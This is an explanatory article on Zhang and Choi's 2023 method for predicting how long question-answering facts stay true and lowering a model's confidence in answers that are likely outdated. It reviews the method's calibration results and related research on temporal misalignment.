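# Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi on Discarding Outdated Facts in Language Models

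## Why do language models give outdated answers with confidence?

Zhang and Choi (2023) proposed in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* that a question-answering system should predict how long each of its answers will stay true. If the system was trained longer ago than that, it should lower its confidence in the answer, and can then withhold it or look up a newer one.

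Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi, then at the University of Texas at Austin, presented the work in December 2023 at EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing. They addressed a problem that comes from how developers build language models. Developers train a model on a huge body of text that stops at some date, then keep the model in service for months or years because retraining is expensive. Users go on asking about the present, and researchers call this mismatch between the text and the questions temporal misalignment.

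How much a model's performance drops as its training data ages depends on the task. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, measured the drop on eight tasks with GPT-2, an early language model. Over five years, a classifier that guesses a politician's party from a tweet lost as much as 40 points of F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms. A classifier that predicts the star rating of a Yelp review lost about 1 point. Further training on newer unlabelled text helped only a little, and labelled examples from the same period as the test data helped far more. In tasks like these, the language, the topics and the mix of labels all change together. The problem is more direct in question answering, where the correct answer changes while the question stays word for word the same.

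### Three dates and a gap

Zhang and Choi keep track of three dates:

- The training date, $t_M$, is the date of the latest document in the model's training data.
- The evidence date, $t_E$, is the date of the documents that the system consults before answering, if it consults any. A system with 2018 training data can read a 2021 copy of Wikipedia.
- The question date, $t_q$, is the day on which somebody asks.

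The misalignment period is the question date minus the training date:

$$m = t_q - t_M$$

If a model's training data is from 2018 and a question is from 2021, the gap $m$ is three years. (The paper's formula reverses the subtraction, which would make $m$ negative, but its experiments use three years.) An answer is suspect when $m$ is larger than $d$, the fact's duration.

One of the paper's examples is "Where are the next Summer Olympics?" In 2006 the answer was Beijing, and each answer lasts four years. If a system trained on 2006 data is asked the question in 2011, $m = 5$ and $d = 4$, so it should lower its confidence in "Beijing". The rule is approximate, as Zhang and Choi acknowledge, because it ignores how long the fact had already been true when training ended. Beijing had been the answer since 2004, so it expired in 2008. But in 2009 $m$ would be only 3, and the rule would not lower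 the system's confidence.

### False, expired and overconfident answers

A language model trained in 2018 might answer "China" when asked which country has the most people. That was correct for generations, until India's population overtook China's in 2023. Better training in 2018 might have prevented an ordinary error such as "Brazil", which has never been correct, but it could not have prevented this one because "China" was still the correct answer then.

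Overconfidence is a different fault, in the confidence score attached to an answer. Suppose the system answers "China" with a confidence of 0.95. This answer alone can't show whether 0.95 is too high, because that depends on how often the system is right across all the answers it gives at 0.95. If it is right 60% of the time, the score is too high for every answer in that group, including the correct ones.

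Language models tend to give outdated answers with high confidence because the usual way of calculating confidence doesn't account for today's date. The simplest confidence score is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, and training raises that probability for statements that fit the training text. A fact that was true and often repeated in 2018 therefore gets the same high score in 2021 as it did in 2018.

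Even a better confidence score can be high for an outdated answer. In *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) argued that a model's own probability is a poor guide to correctness in question answering, where the range of possible answers is enormous. They trained a second, small program, called a calibrator, to predict whether the main system's answer is correct, using the model's probabilities and a numerical representation of the question. On reading-comprehension tests, it judged correctness 5–10% more accurately than earlier calibrators. Zhang and Choi reused this design in their 2023 paper, but they trained their calibrators against answers from 2018, so the score estimates the chance that an answer would have been marked correct in 2018.

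In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,511 queries by whether the answer had changed after each model's cutoff. They found that the models' internal activations carry a signal of such change, separate from the signals of being correct or unsure. This suggests that a check based only on confidence will miss the signal, whichever confidence score it uses.

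### How to measure confidence

A system is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. A well-calibrated system can still be usually wrong. For example, one that reports a confidence of 0.2 and is right one time in five is perfectly calibrated. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found no noticeable correlation between calibration and accuracy across BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks.

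The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Zhang and Choi sort the answers by confidence, divide them into ten groups of equal size, and calculate the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group. ECE is the average of the ten gaps, and lower is better.

A hypothetical example shows how calibration can change over time. A system gives five answers at confidence 0.9 and five at 0.4. In 2018, four of the first five and two of the second five are right. By 2021, two of the correct high-confidence answers and one of the correct low-confidence answers are outdated.

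| | Confidence | Accuracy in 2018 | Gap in 2018 | Accuracy in 2021 | Gap in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High group | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Low group | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| ECE | | | 0.05 | | 0.35 |

The system is the same and so are its confidence scores, yet ECE has risen sevenfold.

A remedy can lower ECE without identifying which answers are outdated. In the example, subtracting 0.35 from every confidence shrinks the 2021 gaps to 0.15 each, so ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.15. AUROC would not change, because it depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, AUROC falls from 0.71 in 2018 to 0.62 in 2021 (counting ties as half).

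The remaining measure concerns abstention, which means withholding an answer when confidence is below a threshold. Whoever sets the threshold normally uses past data. Zhang and Choi's RC@55 tests whether it still works later. They set the threshold so that 55% of the answers above it are correct against the 2018 answers, then apply the same threshold in 2021 and measure accuracy again. If the same confidence scores still corresponded to the same accuracy, the result would still be 55%.

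### What three years did to two systems

The test questions come from *SituatedQA*, a dataset that Zhang and Choi built earlier (2021). Crowd workers marked about 9,000 questions from four public collections by whether the answer depends on when somebody asks. In some collections, up to 30% of the questions were time-dependent. For time-dependent questions from one collection, Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, workers then wrote a short timeline with the current answer, the previous answer and the date each became true. They used a February 2021 copy of Wikipedia, and a second worker checked each timeline in the development and test sets. A large share of the previous answers had lasted only about a year.

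The 2023 paper uses 322 of these questions. Between 2018 and 2021, the answer changed for 157 of them and stayed the same for 165. Natural Questions supplies the 2018 answers and SituatedQA the 2021 ones, so Zhang and Choi could score the same systems against both sets of answers.

They tested two systems. T5 is a language model that answers from memory, without consulting documents. DPR finds relevant passages in Wikipedia, in this comparison a copy from December 2018, and picks out a span of text as its answer. Accuracy here means exact match, so an answer counts as correct only if it is the same string as the one in the key, apart from small formatting differences.

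| System | Answer key | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | RC@55 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 2018 | 36.0 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 55.0 |
| T5 | 2021 | 17.4 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 27.2 |
| DPR | 2018 | 37.9 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 55.0 |
| DPR | 2021 | 17.1 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 22.4 |

Accuracy roughly halved and ECE roughly doubled. Users would probably notice the change in RC@55 most. At a confidence threshold where answers were more likely right than wrong in 2018, about three in four were wrong three years later.

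Accuracy fell by about as much as it would have if outdated answers were the only cause. If T5 and DPR had been equally good on questions whose answers changed and questions whose answers didn't, keeping only the 51% of answers that stayed true would have left T5 at 18.4% and DPR at 19.4%. With 322 questions, each accuracy has a sampling error of two or three percentage points, which is far too small to explain the fall but could easily explain the gap between T5 and DPR.

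The figures overstate the problem for everyday questions, though. Annotators had marked every question in the test set as time-dependent, while SituatedQA estimates that only about 16.5% of the questions in the open-domain version of Natural Questions depend on time or place. Both systems were also small even for 2023, and their error rates don't show how current models would perform.

### Why not update the system?

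Two obvious remedies are to edit the model's parameters so that it gives the new fact, or to give the system an up-to-date collection of documents. Zhang and Choi called both incomplete, because someone has to identify which facts need updating and keep supplying current ones. Earlier papers from Choi's group had found other problems with each.

Giving a system newer documents corrects only some of its outdated answers. In the SituatedQA experiments, DPR with its 2018 Wikipedia was right on 7.2% of the questions whose answers had since changed. Swapping in the 2021 Wikipedia raised that to 11.5%, compared with 26.6% on questions whose answers had stayed the same. Only extra training on newer answers brought a larger gain, to 17.2%. Real collections are also likely to mix current pages with ones that are years old. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge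 Conflicts*, simulated such mixtures by changing the answer in only some of the retrieved passages. The contradictions barely lowered the systems' confidence, and the systems tended to choose the answer that matched their training, which for an outdated fact would be the old one. Chen, Zhang and Choi had moderate success teaching systems to abstain when the evidence conflicted.

Editing has a different defect, in that the new fact does not spread. To test for this, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected sentences in *Entity Cloze By Date* about things that came into existence between 2017 and 2021, sorted them by year, and blanked out words for a model to fill in. In *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023) inserted one-sentence definitions of such things into a model and checked whether it filled in the blanks better. They measured perplexity,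 which is lower when the model gives the true words a higher probability. For the model GPT-Neo, perplexity started at 38.8 and fell only to 36.8 after retraining on the definition. A specialised editing method raised it to 48.6, while putting the definition in the prompt lowered it to 22.5.

Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023), in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, did better by training the model to make the same predictions without an entity's definition as it makes with the definition in the prompt. This worked for up to 150 new entities at once, but still not as well as putting the definition in the prompt. These tests involve new entities rather than changed facts, so they are only indirect evidence about outdated answers. Still, they suggest that editing is a weak fix even when the new fact is available.

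The 2023 proposal is appealing because a model can predict how long an answer will stay true without knowing the new answer or being told that the old one has changed. The test questions come from the group's work on time-dependent answers, and the confidence scores come from the work on calibration.

### Answer keys expire too

The problem persists in models newer than those of 2023, and the benchmarks researchers use to judge factual accuracy also contain outdated answers. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five popular benchmarks, including Natural Questions, and eight models released between July 2023 and September 2024. They searched the web in July 2025 for current answers to the benchmarks' time-sensitive questions and compared these with the official answers. The share of official answers that were out of date ranged from 24% in Natural Questions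 to 64% in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. For example, SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, still lists China as the most populous country.

Those percentages apply only to time-sensitive questions, which make up 2% to 20% of the total, depending on the benchmark. Outdated answers account for under 1% of all questions in TriviaQA and about 9% in BoolQ. Human reviewers judged only about 90% of the search results accurate, so some answers may have been counted as outdated because of search errors.

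Still, depending on the model and the benchmark, between 8% and 24% of responses to time-sensitive questions were up to date but were marked wrong because the answer key was old. Old documents also led models to outdated answers. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and Jiang and colleagues tested the models with and without it. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with current facts more often than with the old key, by 2.7 percentage points. With the passage, it favoured the old key by 12.2 points. A system that recognises an outdated fact and declines to repeat it will score worse on such a benchmark than one that repeats it.

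## How can a system predict how long a fact will stay true?

Zhang and Choi call their task fact duration prediction. Given a statement, the system predicts how long the statement stays true. It is given neither supporting documents nor the date the fact became true, so it must estimate the duration from the statement's wording and from what it learned in training.

### From a statement to a duration

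One of the paper's examples pairs the question "Who are the judges on Asia Got Talent?" with the answer "Vanness Wu", which was correct from 2015 to 2017. A small language model merges the two into the statement "Vanness Wu is the judge on Asia Got Talent". Zhang and Choi then add a comma, the word "lasting" and two blanks, because a duration usually needs a number and a unit. The true duration is two years.

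The predictor is built on BERT, a language model from 2018 that learned by filling in missing words, which is why the question takes the form of a sentence with blanks. But BERT doesn't write the missing words here. It turns each position in the sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the surrounding text. Zhang and Choi average the vectors for the two blanks and feed the result into a small neural network. They built two versions:

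- The classifier assigns a probability to each of 13 durations, which range from seconds to centuries. During training, the class closest to the true duration counts as correct.
- The regression model outputs one number, the logarithm of the duration in seconds. Its training penalty is the squared difference between the predicted and true logarithms, $(\log \hat{d} - \log d)^2$.

On a logarithmic scale, predicting two years for a one-year fact is as large an error as predicting 20 years for a ten-year fact. Without that scale, errors on a few facts that last for generations would dominate training. Larger language models seem to represent time in a similar way. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) found that seven of them encode planning horizons on a logarithmic scale, although a planning horizon differs from the lifespan of a fact.

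### Where the durations came from

SituatedQA supplied 377 examples for development and 322 for testing, but none for training. Zhang and Choi therefore used distant supervision, which means extracting training labels automatically from data collected for other purposes.

Zhang and Choi's first source of training data was TimeQA, a set of questions built on Wikidata, a public database that records when many of its facts began and ended. TimeQA covers 70 kinds of relation, such as where a person lived or which team a player belonged to. They removed the dates from the questions, turned each question and answer into a statement, and measured the time from the start of one answer to the start of the next. This gave them 11,708 training examples. In one, the businessman Patrick Burns lived in Oshawa, Ontario, from 1856 to 1878, so the duration is 22 years.

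The second source, TimePre, contains 24,089 training examples from CNN and Daily Mail articles. Its creators searched for phrases that mention a length of time, such as a goalkeeper's "new 12 month contract". These labels are noisier estimates of how long a fact stays true. For example, one article says Jorge Ramos "has been the face of Univision's News broadcast" for 24 years, which is how long the fact had been true so far, not how long it would last.

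For the SituatedQA test, the true duration is the time between the start of the previous answer and the start of the 2021 answer. Some answers began and ended in the same year, and the annotations didn't include their length in months. Zhang and Choi set all of these durations to one month.

### How accurate were the predictions?

Zhang and Choi report that their models predicted 65% of the SituatedQA durations to within three years, compared with 11% for always guessing the average duration. The models' mean error was still about eight years, compared with 10.6 years for always guessing the average. The table gives the mean error in years, the mean squared error in logarithms, and a score for the durations of everyday events (discussed below).

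| Model | Training data | Error (years) | Squared log error | Event score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average guess | none | 10.61 | 5.42 | 41.3 |
| Classifier | Wikidata | 8.45 | 4.20 | 41.3 |
| Classifier | News | 8.77 | 40.51 | 57.7 |
| Classifier | Both | 8.37 | 6.28 | 57.2 |
| Regression | Wikidata | 8.40 | 3.75 | 41.0 |
| Regression | News | 8.99 | 38.48 | 57.8 |
| Regression | Both | 8.15 | 3.58 | 57.8 |

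A predictor can be close most of the time and still have a large mean error. Suppose ten facts last 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 8 and 70 years. Always guessing the average, 10 years, is within three years for only one fact and has a mean error of 12 years. Always guessing 3 years is within three years for eight of the ten, but the mean error is still 8.2 years because the 70-year fact alone adds 67 years to the total error.

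This example also shows a weakness in the comparison. Somebody who guesses 3 every time knows nothing about the individual facts but still easily beats the average guess. So the gap between 65% and 11% shows that the models learned roughly how long such facts tend to last, but not that they can tell a two-year fact from an eight-year one. Zhang and Choi did not report the tougher baseline of always guessing the median duration.

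The error in years is also a poor guide because it can be small even when a prediction is far too short. The regression model trained only on news has a squared log error of 38.48. If the logarithms are natural, its typical prediction is off by a factor of about 500. But its mean error in years is only 8.99, better than the average guess. A model that always answered "five minutes" would do about as well, since each error would be about as long as the fact stays true, and most of these facts last only a few years.

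The regression models usually had smaller errors overall, but the classifier was more often right to within one year, which helps explain why it later did better at adjusting confidence. The classifier could choose from only 13 durations, so even if it always chose the closest one, it would be off by 4.18 years on average.

Replacing BERT with DeBERTa, a newer related model, didn't help. With DeBERTa, the regression model trained on Wikidata has an error of 8.4 years and a squared log error of 3.76, almost exactly what it had with BERT. These figures come from an appendix table whose two column headings appear to be swapped, so they are reversed here. As printed, the table shows an error in years half as large as BERT's.

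### Lifespans of facts and lengths of events

Predicting how long a fact will stay true seems similar to predicting how long an event, such as a college tour, will take. Researchers call the ability to predict an event's duration temporal common sense, and MC-TACO is a standard test of it. Each item gives a sentence, asks about an event in it, and offers several possible durations. Zhang and Choi selected every option close enough to their model's prediction and scored the selection by F1.

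Training on one task helped little with the other. Models trained on Wikidata did no better on MC-TACO than the average guess, while models trained on news scored about 16 points higher. On SituatedQA, the news-trained models had log errors around ten times as large as the Wikidata-trained ones.

Zhang and Choi attribute much of this to the range of durations in each dataset. Most facts in TimeQA and SituatedQA last from months to decades, while news text and MC-TACO cover a much wider range. Common sense is enough to distinguish facts that last seconds from facts that last years, but to estimate how long LeBron James will play for his current team, a system also has to know that he is a basketball player and that basketball players change teams every few years. Training on both sources gave the regression model the best or tied-best score on both tasks, while the classifier's results were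 mixed.

### Facts that never expire

Zhang and Choi's method gives an answer in SituatedQA or TimeQA a duration only if another answer has already replaced it. This implies that the duration data leaves out facts that never change, as well as the current answer to any question, however long it has lasted. The classifier can still choose "centuries", but the Wikidata training data contains no permanent facts from which it could learn when to do so.

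The television series Touching Evil shows how a duration prediction can be wrong. The series had ended, and its episode count was 16 in both 2018 and 2021. The model predicted that this answer would last one year, so over the three-year gap it would treat a correct answer as expired. The official label of one week is even less accurate. It describes the previous answer, presumably from when new episodes were still coming out. A model that matched the label would therefore score better on the benchmark while making a less accurate prediction for the finished series.

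Past durations can also mislead. Zhang and Choi point out that the record for the world's tallest building is broken more often as technology advances. They suggest that later work could model facts that change at regular intervals, which their system doesn't treat separately.

Including facts that have not changed may not fill the gap. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, criticise an earlier dataset that counted a fact as stable if it stayed the same between 2021 and January 2024. By that test, an athlete's team would be a stable fact if the athlete happened not to change teams in those years. To avoid this, they chose 18 relations that are stable by nature, such as place of birth, and took their changing facts from 27 others.

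### Expiry dates and curves

Almquist and Jatowt (2019) worked on a similar problem for ordinary sentences. In *Towards Content Expiry Date Determination*, they predicted a sentence's validity period, using 1,762 sentences from blogs, news and Wikipedia. Their classifier used hand-designed features, such as sentence length, to choose among fixed classes like hours, days and weeks.

A validity period and a fact duration start at different points. *Temporal Validity Change Prediction* (Wenzel and Jatowt, 2024) defines a validity period as the time from when somebody writes a statement until the information stops being valid. This is closer to what a question-answering system needs. In the Olympics example, only two of Beijing's four years remained in 2006, so a system that predicted the remaining time would have recognized in 2009 that the answer had expired.

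Wenzel and Jatowt also showed that a single statement may not contain enough information to predict how long it will stay true. "I am driving home from work" stays valid for longer if the next message mentions a massive traffic jam. They collected 5,055 such pairs, built from 1,685 tweets, in which the second message lengthens, shortens or doesn't affect the validity of the first. The tweets mostly stay valid for hours, but context also matters for the statement about Touching Evil, where adding "the series has ended" would change any sensible estimate of how long the episode count will stay correct.

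Goel, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Chronocept*, replaced the single duration with a curve over time. They wanted to represent information that becomes relevant after a delay, or fades slowly after a peak. Their curve is a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side:

$$f(x) = \frac{2\,\phi(z)\,\Phi(\alpha z)}{\omega}, \qquad \text{where } z = \frac{x-\xi}{\omega}$$

Here $x$ is the time since publication on a logarithmic scale, $\phi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is its running total. The model has to predict the curve's position $\xi$, width $\omega$ and skew $\alpha$.

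This is a richer description, but the models could barely predict it. Goel and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write 1,254 single sentences and 524 longer passages, and students drew the curves. Two annotators agreed well on each curve, but the best models explained only about 13% of the variation in the three numbers. The data are also of little use for judging the facts in SituatedQA, because the average position of the curve for single sentences works out to about three hours after publication.

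Permanent facts are a problem here as well. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their data have no label for them. They would also be hard to add, because the total area under a probability distribution must be 1. A fact that is certain to be true at every moment would need a flat line at height 1 that goes on forever, which has infinite area beneath it.

*Chronofy* (2026) uses a simpler curve, in which validity decays exponentially with age: $V = e^{-\beta \Delta t}$. A larger $\beta$ makes information expire faster. On 897 questions about news, a score based on these values had an AUROC of 0.479, slightly worse than guessing, while the language model's own confidence reached 0.556. According to the paper, every passage in the test was already relevant to its question, so the validity values varied too little to be useful. Exponential decay also suits some facts badly because it assumes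 the same risk of expiry every day, but the host of the next Olympics, for example, changes on a schedule.

### What language models already encode about change

A different approach is to ask whether a language model already distinguishes facts that can change from facts that can't. Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024), in *MULAN*, tested six models with about 7 billion parameters each. They took 35 relations from Wikidata and sorted them into three classes:

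- 12 relations have one answer that never changes, such as a person's place of birth.
- 10 relations have several answers that never change, such as the countries that border Germany.
- 13 relations are mutable, such as the team a footballer plays for.

The relations with several permanent answers serve as a control, because a model might distinguish birthplaces from football teams only by the number of answers each has. Its training text may link the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon to both Juventus and Paris Saint-Germain, just as it links Germany to its neighbours France and the Netherlands.

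Fierro and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to label each fact as mutable or immutable from the model's internal representation of the fact's last word. They tested the probe on relations left out of training. Its accuracy was mostly between 0.85 and 0.89 when the immutable facts had one answer, and between 0.74 and 0.88 when they had several. A classifier given only the words of the sentence templates reached 0.64 and 0.60 respectively, so wording alone did not fully explain the probe's accuracy. Differences in how well known the people and places were did not explain it either.

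Fierro and colleagues also measured how easy it was to learn the distinction between mutable and immutable facts, by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the model's representations. For LLaMA, the true labels for mutable facts and single-answer immutable facts took 610 bits. When they assigned the labels to relations at random, the labels took 4,880 bits.

The probe covers the permanent facts that the duration labels leave out, but it doesn't estimate how long a fact will stay true. A prime minister and a national capital can both change, but a three-year gap matters much more for the prime minister. The probe also differs from the signal that Elbadry and colleagues found, which concerns whether a particular fact has changed since the model's cutoff.

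Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs*, repeated several of the MULAN experiments but did not report a new run of the probes. They confirmed that models are less accurate and less confident on mutable facts, although most of the new scores were well below the original ones. They also re-examined the claim that mutable facts are easier to update. In that test, the model is prompted to imagine that a fact is different, and the update succeeds if it then gives the new answer.

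The claim that models update mutable facts more readily held in a retest of the four original models, but not consistently across three sizes of a newer model, Gemma 3. The middle size updated mutable facts more readily than single-answer immutable ones (47% versus 38%), but the difference was less than one percentage point for the smallest and largest sizes. On a second dataset, DynamicQA, changing facts were harder to update in three of the four original models. But DynamicQA identifies changing facts by how often people edited them on Wikipedia, and more than half of its "temporal" facts had only one more edit than the static ones. Some of those edits may have been corrections.

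Even a model that recognises that a fact can change may not use this when it answers. Wallat and colleagues gave models passages that conflicted with what they had learned, and used another model to check their written reasoning. When the passage reported a real change from 2025, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, considered whether the fact could change in 91% of cases and used that judgment in 63%. When the passage contradicted a permanent fact, the figures were 79% and 3.5%. Telling the model to pay special attention to whether the answer could change raised its accuracy on the updated facts from 64% to 75%, but its accuracy on the permanent facts, where it should have rejected the false passage, stayed at 34%.

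## How does a predicted duration change confidence, and how much does it help?

Zhang and Choi's method takes a system's answer, confidence score and predicted duration, and lowers the score according to how long ago training ended. It uses a separate rule for each of their duration models, because the classifier outputs 13 probabilities and the regression model outputs a single number.

### The two rules

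With the classifier, the new confidence $c_m$ is the original confidence $c$ multiplied by the probability that the fact lasts at least as long as the misalignment period $m$:

$$c_m = c \times P(d \ge m)$$

The original confidence estimates the chance that the answer was correct in 2018. The product therefore estimates the chance that it was correct then and has stayed correct since. When training ends, $m$ is zero and the rule leaves the confidence unchanged. As $m$ grows, the multiplier shrinks and lowers the confidence.

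With the regression model, the rule is all or nothing:

$$c_m = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } d > m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

After three years, confidence in an answer falls to zero if its predicted duration is 2.9 years but doesn't change if the prediction is 3.1 years.

A poster by Zhang and Choi gives two examples of questions asked in 2021 of a system trained in 2018, so $m$ is three years. The system answers "Burj Khalifa" with 90% confidence when asked for the tallest building in the world. The classifier predicts that this answer will last about ten years and gives it a 5% chance of expiring within three, so the new confidence is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%. The system answers "Pink" with 80% confidence when asked who sang the American anthem at the Super Bowl. A different singer performs almost every year, and the classifier gives this answer a 90% chance of expiring, so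 the new confidence is 0.80 × 0.10, or 8%.

The system's answer is still "Pink", though. Neither rule changes any answers, so accuracy stays the same. The benefit has to come from better decisions about which answers to show, withhold or check.

### Results after three years

Zhang and Choi compared both rules with an oracle that knows which answers changed between 2018 and 2021 and sets their confidence to zero. In the table, RC@55 is the 2021 accuracy of answers above a confidence threshold that gave 55% accuracy in 2018. The last column is the average drop in confidence, in percentage points.

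| System | Adjustment | ECE | AUROC | RC@55 (%) | Drop in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | None | 0.265 | 0.766 | 27.2 | 0 |
| T5 | Regression | 0.185 | 0.709 | 32.4 | 23.2 |
| T5 | Classifier | 0.131 | 0.765 | 29.3 | 15.1 |
| T5 | Oracle | 0.116 | 0.749 | 47.8 | 25.8 |
| DPR | None | 0.433 | 0.629 | 22.4 | 0 |
| DPR | Regression | 0.268 | 0.601 | 26.1 | 34.0 |
| DPR | Classifier | 0.235 | 0.654 | 43.5 | 20.9 |
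| DPR | Oracle | 0.172 | 0.708 | 38.7 | 36.9 |

The classifier cut ECE by 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR. The 50–60% reduction claimed in the paper's introduction is closer to the oracle's cuts of 56% and 60%.

ECE is also easy to lower on this test because more than four in five answers are wrong. A system that reported zero confidence in every answer would be useless, since it would never distinguish a good answer from a bad one. But its ECE would equal its accuracy, about 0.174 for T5 and 0.171 for DPR. That is lower than the regression rule's ECE on both systems and the classifier's on DPR, and it matches the oracle's on DPR. Of the two rules' results, only the classifier's 0.131 for T5 is lower.

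Adjusting confidence barely improved AUROC, which depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The regression rule lowered AUROC for both systems, and the classifier left it unchanged for T5 and raised it slightly for DPR, although Zhang and Choi write that adjustment improved the calibration metrics "across the board". Even the oracle lowered T5's AUROC. Setting a wrong answer's confidence to zero can't lower AUROC, so T5 must already have given the new answer to some of the questions that changed, and the oracle set the confidence of those correct answers to zero too.

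On RC@55, the classifier's adjustment barely helped T5, whose accuracy above the threshold rose from about 27% to 29%. DPR's rose from 22.4% to 43.5%, but that is higher than the oracle's 38.7%, which is a reason for caution. Zhang and Choi don't report how many answers remained above the threshold. If there were only a few dozen, a handful of lucky ones could move the figure by ten points.

Zhang and Choi also compared adjusting confidence with giving DPR a newer copy of Wikipedia. The 2021 copy raised accuracy from 17.1% to 19.6%, but ECE fell only to 0.370 and RC@55 rose only to 25.4%. Using the classifier to adjust confidence, with the 2018 copy, did better on every calibration measure. Users who want current answers still need the newer documents, but Zhang and Choi conclude that adjustment can be the better choice for those who want reliable confidence scores or only want to see high-confidence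 answers.

### Why the classifier did better

The classifier's duration errors were slightly larger than the regression model's, yet it beat regression on ECE and AUROC for both systems, though regression had the better RC@55 for T5. Part of the reason is that most duration errors don't change the rule's result. If a fact lasts ten years and the model predicts 30, the error is 20 years, but both durations are above three, so the result is the same. In one of the paper's examples, about who holds the NFL record for passing yards, the model predicted one year and the label was three, but the prediction still correctly marked the 2018 answer, Peyton Manning, as expired.

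Zhang and Choi's two explanations are that the classifier was more often right to within one year and that it can hedge by spreading its probability over several durations. They also tried two rules that use the classifier without hedging, which helps separate these explanations. One rule uses only the most likely duration, and the other uses the average duration, weighted by probability. Both then keep or remove all of the confidence, as the regression rule does.

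Suppose the classifier gives a 45% chance to five years, 30% to one year and 25% to one month, and the original confidence is 0.8. After three years:

- The main rule multiplies 0.8 by 0.45, which gives 0.36.
- The most likely duration is five years, so the second rule leaves the confidence at 0.8.
- The average duration is about 2.6 years, so the third rule sets the confidence to zero.

Using only the classifier's most likely duration had almost no effect. It lowered average confidence by 2.6 points for T5 and 3.9 for DPR, and ECE fell only to 0.249 and 0.403. So the classifier's advantage comes mostly from spreading probability across several durations, and its better one-year precision can't explain much by itself.

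The average-duration rule, by contrast, removed at least four-fifths of the total confidence in both systems, so its ECE scores are almost the same as those for reporting zero confidence everywhere. A footnote in the paper describes it as worse than the main rule, but its ECE for DPR was lower (0.177 versus 0.235). Taking the better rule for each system would give cuts of 51% and 59%, which is another possible source of the "50–60%".

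Hedging also does less harm to the ranking when a prediction is wrong. If the regression model wrongly predicts that a fact has changed, it lowers a correct answer's confidence from 0.9 to zero, which ranks it below every answer that kept any confidence. The classifier might lower the same answer to 0.4, which still ranks it above many weak answers.

### How much comes from knowing which facts expire?

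A uniform cut in confidence can lower ECE too, so Zhang and Choi tested one for comparison. They subtracted the same amount from every score, stopping at zero, and chose the amount so that total confidence fell as much as it did with the classifier.

| System | Adjustment | ECE | AUROC | RC@55 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Same for every question | 0.180 | 0.757 | 30.5 |
| T5 | Per question | 0.131 | 0.765 | 29.3 |
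| DPR | Same for every question | 0.259 | 0.627 | 25.6 |
| DPR | Per question | 0.235 | 0.654 | 43.5 |

Lowering confidence uniformly achieved about 63% of the classifier's improvement in ECE for T5 and 88% for DPR. Most of the gain therefore comes from being less confident overall, rather than from distinguishing facts that change quickly, such as who sings at the Super Bowl, from those that change slowly, such as facts about tall buildings.

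The paper concludes that per-question adjustment outperforms uniform adjustment. On RC@55, per-question adjustment was clearly better for DPR, but uniform adjustment was slightly better for T5. Per-question adjustment had the higher AUROC for both systems, by 0.008 and 0.027. Only about 55 of each system's 322 answers were correct in 2021, so each AUROC has a sampling error of roughly 0.04. Comparing two methods on the same answers reduces that error, but probably not enough to make a difference of 0.008 meaningful.

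The uniform cut in confidence may also look better here than it would in normal use. About half of the test answers had changed, so a large cut across all answers was roughly right. If a system mostly received questions about permanent facts, the same cut would make its confidence far too low. A good duration predictor should have a bigger advantage there, but Zhang and Choi didn't test that mix of questions.

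All these results come from one set of 322 questions and one three-year gap. Zhang and Choi trained each duration model only once, so it's unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs.

### When does the clock start?

As in the Olympics example, both rules ignore how long a fact had already been true when training ended. Zhang and Choi also give a more accurate test. If $t_s$ is the date when the answer became true, it has expired when

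$$t_s + d < t_M + m$$

where $t_M$ is the training date, so the right-hand side is simply the date of the question. They left $t_s$ out for simplicity.

One of Zhang and Choi's examples is the question "When did the last volcano erupt in Iceland?" The answer from 2018 is 2010, and the model predicted that this answer would last ten years. Counting from 2010, it should have expired in 2020, before somebody asks the question in 2021. But the rule compares the ten years with the three-year gap between 2018 and 2021, so it keeps the confidence high, even though a new eruption had begun on 19 March 2021.

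The error can be large for facts that change on a schedule. Suppose each answer lasts exactly four years, and training ends at a random point in that period. Three years later, 75% of the answers have expired. A perfect duration predictor would output four years, so both rules would leave confidence in every answer unchanged. The problem disappears only if a fact is equally likely to change on any day, because its age then doesn't matter.

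The Iceland example may have a second problem. Its official duration label is seven years, which implies that the previous answer dated from 2014, when Bárðarbunga erupted. If so, "2010" was already out of date when training ended, and even the more accurate test would start from a wrong answer.

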